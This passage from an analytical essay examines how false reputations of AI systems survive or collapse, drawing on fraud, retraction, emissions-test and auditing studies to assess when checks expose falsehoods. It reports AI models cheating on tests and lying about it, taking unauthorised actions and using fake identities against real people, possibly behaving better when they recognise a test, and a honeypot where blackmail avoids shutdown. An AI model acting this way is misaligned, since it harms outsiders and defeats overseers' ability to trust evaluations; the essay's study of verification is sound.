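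The first assumption appears to hold. Despite Andersen's reputation after Enron, its clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, there was no longer a statistically significant difference between the groups. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, the method would have exaggerated the amount of hidden fraud. The second assumption is almost certainly false, since even very suspicious auditors miss things. This makes the method understate hidden fraud, so the true detection rate was probably below a third.

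There are two other reasons for caution. There were 168 corrections but only 21 frauds that auditors detected. Dyck and colleagues also use the word "fraud" loosely, because the companies settled out of court and nobody established that they intended to deceive.

The estimate that two thirds of cases are still hidden can't be applied directly to false claims about AI, because it describes large public companies. These must publish accounts and pay auditors to examine them every year, and their shareholders can sue. There is no comparable routine for checking what a developer says about its model. Many AI companies are also private or small, and among smaller public companies the estimated detection rate for securities fraud was 29 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for large ones. On the other hand, outsiders can rerun some benchmarks in an afternoon, which they can't do with a company's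 accounts. The hidden share could be higher or lower for AI, and it probably differs greatly between maths scores and claims about internal safety tests.

The method could be used for AI if a firm that tested models for many developers collapsed in a scandal and all its clients had to have their models retested. Researchers could then compare the errors that emerged with those found at other developers.

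### Reputations that survive discovery

Discovery has so far appeared to end a false reputation. Scientific papers are a good test of this, because journals announce retractions publicly and later papers show whether researchers noticed them.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined citations of 7,813 retracted papers, mostly in biomedicine. In a collection of freely available articles, they found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. They searched in and around each passage for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the results by hand. Only 722 of the passages (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction, which suggests they used them for the same purposes.

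Retraction does have some effect. In an earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, 96 per cent of 250 retracted papers received fewer citations afterwards than in an equally long period before. An author who cites a retracted paper may also be using a part that is still sound. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 94.6 per cent of citations that don't mention the retraction, since a careful author would normally tell readers about it.

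A simpler explanation is that many of the citing authors didn't know about the retraction. They may have saved a copy of the paper years earlier or taken the reference from another article. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that 22 of 120 retracted papers weren't clearly labelled as retracted in any version available online. Authors who cite notorious papers acknowledge the retraction much more often. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism became a public scandal, and the journal fully retracted it in 2010. Hsiao and Schneider report that 72 per cent of citations to it between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction.

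The original Epic Sepsis Model was also still in use at more than 100 health care organisations in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study exposed its problems and three years after Epic released a better version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. Some of these organisations may have tested the original and found that it works well enough for their patients, as it did at the best of the four sites. Others may know about its problems and no longer trust it, but lack the staff to replace it.

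### Reputations that collapse without a discovery

A false rumour can also make people stop believing a true claim. Such rumours seldom ruined sound American banks, which could answer them by paying their depositors. An AI company can answer a rumour that its model can't do arithmetic equally well, because anyone can check. A rumour that the model sometimes leaks customers' files is harder to answer, because a thousand conversations without a leak will not reassure everyone.

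Customers may also leave even if they don't believe the rumour. Suppose a hospital's managers know that a small company's X-ray system works, but they expect other hospitals to believe the rumour and cancel their contracts. The company would then go out of business and stop maintaining the system, so the managers might sensibly cancel first.

### When discovery makes a difference

A reputation can therefore survive after people discover that it is false, and it can also collapse even though it is true. The outcome depends on whether the people who rely on a claim change what they do. They are much more likely to do so when they learn the truth, know that others have learned it, and have an alternative.

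Most researchers who cited retracted papers seem not to have heard about the retractions, although the journals had already discovered the problems.

Knowing what others know matters most when a reputation is valuable because other people believe in it. Suppose ten investors each find out privately that a start-up's AI doesn't work. Each might still buy shares, hoping to sell them later to someone who hasn't heard. A newspaper article ends this, because every investor who reads it knows that the next buyer has probably read it too. That may be why a single article that only cast doubt on Nate's AI was enough to stop the company's next funding round. What others know matters less to a buyer who just wants a tool that works. A programmer can replace a coding model that keeps failing, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

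Nate's investors also had the easy alternative of not investing. A hospital that wants to replace a warning system has to retrain its staff and test the new system, and it may put this off for years. Patients have the least choice. Someone who arrives at the emergency department with an infection is unlikely to know which version of the sepsis model the hospital uses, and is too ill to look for a hospital that uses the other one.

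## Why a false safety reputation can last longer

A company that buys a model to write software will usually find out fairly soon if the model is bad at the job, because the company needs the software. But a safety claim is about something the buyer hopes will never happen. If it does happen, the buyer may not see it, and somebody else may suffer the harm.

### Failures that users do not see

A model that behaves unsafely can still appear to have done its task well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and that most would not admit it when asked. A user who receives a finished task from such a model has little reason to suspect cheating, and if they ask, the model may falsely reassure them.

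Developers have far better records than users, but they miss failures too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search overlooked some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff came across them and discovered a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

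A company did not notice a serious failure for about seven months, even though it had the transcripts and, towards the end, was looking for this kind of incident. Customers could not have found the failure because they had no access to the transcripts.

The harm in these incidents fell on outsiders, as it can with the X-ray system that overlooks tumours. The patient suffers, perhaps years later and in a different hospital, and the manager who bought the system may never hear about it. Listeners corrected the music charts because they could judge the songs themselves. The manager can judge the X-ray system's price and speed, but a dangerous system may do as well on both as a safe one. Patients didn't buy the system, so they can't correct its reputation by buying a different one.

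People harmed by an AI system have a strong reason to complain, and some will sue. But first they have to learn that an AI system was responsible, and which one.

### What an absence of accidents proves

Suppose a system has a reputation for failing dangerously once in 100,000 uses but actually fails once in 10,000. As in the earlier calculation, its users consider only these two possibilities, start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the reputation, and notice every failure. A failure is ten times as likely if the reputation is false, so each one divides the odds by 10. A use without a failure is very slightly more likely if the reputation is true. The average evidence against the reputation from one use is

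0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.00001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.99999) ≈ 0.00014 nats.

Reaching odds of 9 to 1 against the safety reputation requires about 4.39 nats of evidence. Gathering that much takes about 31,000 uses on average, compared with the 29 tasks it took to reach those odds against the exaggerated capability claim.

The system will fail about three times in 31,000 uses on average, but with so few failures, the actual number varies a lot by chance. Nearly one in five groups of users will see at most one failure and end up more confident in the false reputation than before.

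A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. The system has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 uses without failing. Users who see this should raise their odds in favour of the reputation from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Their records are accurate and their reasoning is correct, but they have become more confident in a false reputation. A tester who relied only on counting failures would need about 300,000 consecutive failure-free uses to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses.

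How long a false safety reputation lasts also depends on who sees the failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use the system 1,000 times a year. Together they would reach 31,000 uses in about 11 days, but a hospital that relied only on its own experience would need 31 years. In the first year, about 905 of the hospitals would see no failure and could honestly tell the others that they had never had a problem.

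All this assumes that users notice every failure. If the hospitals notice only one in ten but believe they notice them all, the system will seem to fail once in 100,000 uses, which matches its reputation. More experience will then make them more confident in that reputation. With these numbers, experience raises their confidence on average whenever they miss more than about 61 per cent of the failures.

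Safety reputations may be more fragile than capability reputations when accidents are hard to miss and easy to trace to a particular system, as with self-driving car crashes. In the earlier example, a failed task divided the odds by only 3, while a dangerous failure divides them by 10. Newspapers also report crashes much more readily than mediocre work, and a few conspicuous accidents can ruin a company. The argument is much less plausible for a system that occasionally overlooks a tumour or leaves a security flaw in a program.

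### A good score on a safety test

A tester can put a model in a thousand dangerous or tempting situations in a day and count how often it misbehaves, instead of waiting for rare accidents. The result is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test, and training can accidentally make its behaviour differ between the two.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. The test used fictional situations, called honeypots, that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

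The researchers first generated many similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation, and trained it on those. This helped only a little. New examples in which the model also reasoned about its values worked much better. Finally, the researchers tried a very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows the results, with training text measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

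| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About the same as the larger set |

The last two models seemed equally safe on the test but differed in the researchers' separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result.

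The problem also affected a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on situations like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who repeated the blackmail test would have confirmed the low rate. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment", because it removes the behavior that testers look for without removing much of the underlying problem.

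A safety score can therefore mislead people even when nobody has lied. Here, the engineers were trying to fix a fault, and the score was accurate. Leaked questions distort a mathematics score in much the same way, but a tester can replace them with new ones of the same difficulty. Choosing new situations for a safety test is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might do harm. The wider audit was limited too, and the researchers say a score of zero does not guarantee good behaviour everywhere.

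Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and most of the tests used older and smaller ones. The company had little reason to exaggerate the finding that a near-zero score could mislead, because that finding is unflattering. Outside replication would be more useful for the success of the advice training, which is more flattering to Anthropic.

Inspecting a model's training may not settle whether it is safe either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment fine-tuning, a late stage of training meant to make a model behave as intended. The models could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. An inspector who saw only the fine-tuning would have expected them to behave alike.

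Independent testers face similar limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. That is encouraging, but UK AISI cautions that the method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success. Repeating the same test would not solve this problem.

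### When a model's answers differ from its conduct

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' usual cybersecurity safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of these runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

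In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Configuration errors had left some tasks with no apparent solution, and the testers had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. Even professional testers had relied on the general reputation of alignment training. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with this training needed such an instruction.

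In October, AISI published a study of why the model had behaved this way, based on simulated repetitions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. UK AISI points out in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that such failures also matter outside tests, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

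A tester who had only interviewed Mythos 5 might have concluded that it was safe, because it often gave the right answer. But its answers were a poor guide to what it actually did.

Anthropic did not dispute the facts. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the worst case "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer models did much better in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason, but AISI can't rule out that these models were more careful because they recognised they were being tested.

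Nine in 43 does not estimate how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer, who would have had the safeguards on and a solvable task. But the incident contradicted the assumption that alignment training would keep a model from deceiving outsiders without an explicit instruction. AISI learned this only because its security staff noticed data leaving a test system and investigated.

### What developers leave out

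A developer's reputation depends partly on what it chooses to report. In a 2025 survey of social-impact evaluations, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

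Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject, with 0 for not mentioning it and 3 for describing an evaluation in enough detail for readers to understand it properly. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of this gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers found third-party evaluations by searching for each subject. Those evaluations were likely to cover the subject thoroughly, whereas a developer's general report could lose points for every subject it left out.

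The survey also found that developers had begun to report less. Information about environmental impact became much scarcer after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had shown they could provide it. One of the ten develop
representatives interviewed said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, directly affect the business, or are required by regulation.

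Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. They can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't learn from its answers how much energy its training used or how much its data labellers earned. Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned those workers, and third parties had published very little about them. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence about the things they can't test themselves. The survey measured only how much detail the reports contained, not the quality of the evaluations, so even detailed reports may contain mistakes.

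A system card can leave a false impression through what it omits, even if everything in it is true. Someone who reads a long and careful card may assume that the company has also checked whatever the card doesn't mention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged the problem. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

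### Claims that are too vague to check

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks missing checks are only part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught their models to do well on those tests. The honeypot experiments show that training can do this.

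If the developer claims that the X-ray system "misses fewer than one tumour in a hundred", a hospital with good records could show that this is false, because the claim is precise. But nobody can verify a claim like "We take patient safety extremely seriously", however much access the developer gives them, because it would be compatible with almost any number of missed tumours.

Premise 4 concerns falsehoods that stay undiscovered because nobody checks, but a vague claim may contain no definite falsehood to discover. Customers can still form a definite false belief from it. A careful reader would learn little from a vague assurance of safety, but many people don't read carefully, and a company that repeats the assurance often enough may become known for safety.

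Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone talks about verifying claims. She thinks investigators should form specific hypotheses about risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy the methods that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the company. She accepts that companies will want to keep some technical details secret.

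Her argument is strongest for the risk she discusses. Some other safety claims are already precise enough to check, such as how often a model complies with a given set of dangerous requests. But even a precise claim about a test may do little to answer the broader question that worries people.

### The dispute over Anthropic's reputation

Anthropic has an unusually strong reputation for safety, which its critics think is false. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges.

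*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The share sale raised more than $81 billion. It is hard to say how much of that money depended on the company's reputation for safety, but the signatories clearly thought investors cared about it.

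In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presents the same company very differently. He writes that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". He argues that if nobody careful builds powerful AI, the world will lose its benefits or authoritarian governments will control it. A careful company that succeeds commercially, he thinks, can push its competitors to compete on safety. He also argues that the whole industry must now slow down.

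In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

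Both sides accept many of the same facts. They disagree partly because "a safe AI company" can mean at least three things, and each would need different evidence.

A "safe" AI company could mean one that keeps its safety promises, which outsiders can check by comparing documents. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes Anthropic's original policy as a promise to stop building its tools if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. If these accounts are right, the critics have a good case that Anthropic weakened an important promise.

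A reputation for safety could also mean that a company's models do less harm than its competitors'. Checking that requires tests of different companies' models under the same conditions, and records of the harm they do in use. In AISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. There were ten such runs in total, and the only other model involved was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have done so in one of its 35. That is evidence against Anthropic's models always being the safer choice, but it comes from one set of tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's newer models did better.

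Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, would want the comparison to also include everyday harms. She argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm current AI can do, for example through ordinary chatbot errors.

Finally, "a safe AI company" could mean one whose existence makes a catastrophe less likely. No audit of Anthropic could establish this, because it depends on what its competitors would have done without Anthropic. They might have taken fewer precautions, or moved more slowly with one fewer rival. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If he is right, even a company that did everything Amodei describes could be dangerous.

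The number of signatures does not settle this, because a thousand people who rely on the same public documents have not made a thousand independent checks. An insider may know more. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". But his warning was about the industry and did not by itself show that a particular claim by Anthropic was false.

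The economic theory of reputation suggests that thoughtful essays are weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because a company that only wants to look committed will publish them too. A delay that sets the company back against its competitors is stronger evidence. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could matter a good deal. A company that cared only about appearances might still accept the delay if it expected to gain enough trust in return. Outsiders also can't see whether the training would have begun in November, although evaluators working inside the company might.

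The promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is even harder to check, because it depends on what Anthropic's managers believe. The promise would be a much better test of the company if it specified a measurable result that would make Anthropic stop. Outsiders could then see whether that result had occurred and whether the company had stopped.

People would have to agree on what result is good enough before they could agree that a safety reputation was false. Hospitals and regulators can agree on the conditions for approving an X-ray system, and a system with a false reputation can then fail to meet them. Nobody has agreed on such conditions for a safe AI company. An investor who requires only that Anthropic be more careful than its competitors and a critic who thinks nobody should be building such systems yet could both read all of its internal records, and they might still disagree about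 whether its reputation was false.

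## Which checks would expose which falsehoods

Most claims about AI systems are more definite than the claim that a company is safe. If a developer has misreported a score or hidden a team of human workers, somebody with the right access could show it. But an outsider who runs the wrong check learns nothing, as happened to the investor who tried Nate's shopping app.

According to premise 4, a falsehood about an AI system stays undiscovered without independent verification. Whether that is true depends on the kind of falsehood, because a check that exposes one kind can easily miss another.

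### Six falsehoods and six checks

| What is false or misleading | Check that would expose it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong | An outsider reruns the test | Faults in the test itself |
| The model had already seen the questions | An outsider writes new questions and keeps them private | Mistakes in the private questions |
| The developer submitted a special version | An outsider tests what customers receive | A system that recognises testers, or that changes later |
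| People secretly do the work | An inspector examines operations | Workers at a site the inspector doesn't know about |
| The developer published only its best results | The developer registers its tests in advance | Secret trial runs, or a flattering choice of tests |
| Safeguards are missing or don't work | An outsider examines internal records and questions staff | Whatever the company manages to conceal |

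A rerun is usually the cheapest of these checks, but it would repeat any fault in the test.

Private questions show whether a model has memorised a benchmark, but they are hard to keep private. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so the tester has to send the questions to the developer. A developer that saved the questions could train its next model on them, so a private test is most trustworthy the first time it is used. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the tester instead of the developer.

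To catch a developer that submits a special version, a tester can buy the product like any other customer. The account should be in a name the developer won't recognise, because a company may give important customers special treatment, as Nate allegedly did. An auditor given a version by the developer can also compare it with the public one by asking both the same questions many times. Suppose the auditor's version answers yes to a borderline question 60 per cent of the time and the public version 50 per cent. With 1,000 answers from each, that gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be luck. It would show that the versions differ, but not that either is worse.

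Hidden workers are easiest to find from the inside, in payroll and order records. An outsider might also expose them by placing many orders at once. If 100 people each need three minutes to complete a purchase, 1,000 simultaneous orders will take them half an hour, while software might finish in seconds.

Advance registration means a developer publicly lists its tests, settings and model versions before running anything, and then reports every result. Medical researchers already do this. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register them. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 17 of 30 earlier trials and only 2 of 25 later ones. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the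 whole drop. With registration, readers of a chatbot leaderboard would have known that a published rating was the best of 27 attempts. But a developer could still try out its model in secret and register only the tests it expected to do well on.

Some safeguards can't be checked just by talking to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about and that a customer could not have found by questioning the public model.

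### What remains of premise 4

Premise 4 does not hold in every case, because journalists and ordinary users expose some falsehoods too. It may also overstate what outside testing can do, since some tests would give the same result whether or not the claim being tested was true.

A falsehood stays undiscovered as long as everything its audience sees and hears is what they would expect if the claim were true. This is close to a truism, but a buyer can use it by asking what they would notice if a particular claim were false. A false claim that a model can multiply large numbers won't last, because anyone can test it by asking the model to multiply some. But a developer could falsely claim for years that its staff read every alarm from an internal monitoring system, because customers get the same answers from the model whether or not the staff read them.

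### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the United States for about six years. Testers put a car on rollers in a laboratory, ran it through a fixed sequence of speeds, and measured its exhaust emissions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, software in the car used signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive to recognise the test. The software switched on the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them on the road, where the car gave off much more nitrogen oxide.

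In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work and expected American diesels to be clean. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed when tested on rollers. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggests that the instruments were working and that a diesel car could pass on the road.

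The road test exposed the falsehood because the software didn't detect that it was a test. A hundred more tests on the rollers could not have exposed it, even if everyone at the laboratory was honest and competent.

Discovering the pollution did not immediately reveal its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company did not admit the deception until September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published their results. By then, regulators were threatening not to approve its models for the next year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

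A language model could pass a safety test in a similar way without anyone programming it to. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't rule out that newer models behaved better in its tests because they recognised that they were being tested. Testers can make their scenarios look more like ordinary work, or search the records of what a model did for real users. Searching the records is closer to a road test, but they usually belong to the developer.

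### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. An audit's level describes how confident people can be in its conclusions. The levels range from audits that mostly accept what the company tells the auditors to audits that assume the company may be trying to fool them.

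| Level | Time and access | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; remote testing and a few documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sample logs, interviews | Careless safety practices, selective reporting | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
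| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, short-notice inspections, records that show any tampering | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as it said. Suppose a company reports 100 internal safety tests and has invented the results of five. If auditors repeat ten tests chosen at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that none of the invented ones are among them. A larger sample would be more likely to include one, but auditors still couldn't repeat a test that the company ran and never mentioned.

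Only level 4 would rule out developer deception serious enough to change the conclusion, though Brundage and colleagues accept that no verification system gives an absolute guarantee. At level 3, auditors would catch most concealment, but someone who thought the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat shouldn't rely on them when the stakes are very high.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become so by the middle of the year. They judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, but that with prompt investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI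 companies and might gain from demand for audits, but the paper is open about how much current audits would miss.

Audits at the available levels are therefore much better at finding mistakes than lies. A level 2 audit might well have found the flaws in a model like Epic's sepsis predictor, because a company that has made an honest mistake has no reason to hide its data. But if managers know that a safeguard doesn't work and take some trouble to hide it, the same auditors could spend months there and leave with a favourable opinion.

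### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with perfect access may prefer not to report what it finds. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out. Developers did 68 per cent themselves, and some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. That doesn't prove the money influenced any result. The best evidence of how payment can affect auditors comes from factories in India.

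Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

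1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to back-check some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. Even if the auditors had passed every factory that complied, only 41 of every 93 passes would have been correct. A pass should therefore have raised the regulator's confidence that a factory complied from 41 per cent to no more than 44.

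The auditors may not be to blame for all of the difference, because factories knew when to expect them and could run more cleanly that day, much as Volkswagen's cars did during tests. But 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. It seems unlikely that so many factories hit that narrow range by adjusting their boilers.

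Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. The researchers found a similar improvement when they compared reports by the same audit firms under both systems, so honest auditors had not simply replaced dishonest ones. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters improved most.

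The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes work best in combination. A generous fixed fee does little good if a factory can add a bribe and nobody checks. Back-checks do less if auditors still profit from being known as lenient, since a factory that can choose its auditor will hire a lenient one.

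Copying the scheme for AI would be harder in some ways. Any competent laboratory can measure smoke, but few organisations can judge whether an AI company's safeguards work, so a random draw might pick one that can't. Companies could still pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose from a list of qualified evaluators. Under SB 315 in Illinois, by contrast, large developers hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The law requires a third-party audit of their compliance with its rules every year, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

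### When an audit becomes a ceremony

A more radical objection is that audits can become rituals that reassure people but reveal little. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt offices and procedures because others consider them proper, whether or not they improve the work. Adopting them brings the organisation trust and money. Close inspection might reveal how little the procedures have to do with daily work, so the organisation avoids it or turns it into a formality. For example, a hospital can count how many patients it treats without counting how many it cures.

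The British accounting scholar Michael Power applied similar ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. An auditor may confirm that a hospital has a form for reporting mistakes without finding out how many mistakes it makes. The hospital learns to produce the paperwork that auditors want, and the public hears that it passed an audit. If something goes wrong, people tend to demand more audits.

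"Audited" would then be an accepted status in its own right. People will trust a company that displays the word as long as they think the audit was good, and most of them will never read the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that badly designed outside assessments of AI could protect companies more than they protect the public.

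Gujarat's old system fits the objection. It had certified auditors, standard forms and severe penalties on paper, but everyone involved thought it worked badly. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. An AI developer could likewise write a weak safety policy and hire an auditor to confirm, truthfully, that it had followed the policy.

But the experiment in Gujarat also suggests an answer, which is to check the auditors. A few unpredictable checks can make a large difference, without an endless series of auditors checking one another. By the same formula as for repeated tests, if an auditor falsifies ten audits and each has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, there is only about an 11 per cent chance that none will be back-checked. The college engineers could have been dishonest too, but they had less reason to be, because the factories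 didn't choose them.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body the United States created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that such a body receive the auditors' full reports, including the confidential parts. The public would get a structured statement of what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how far the conclusion can be trusted.

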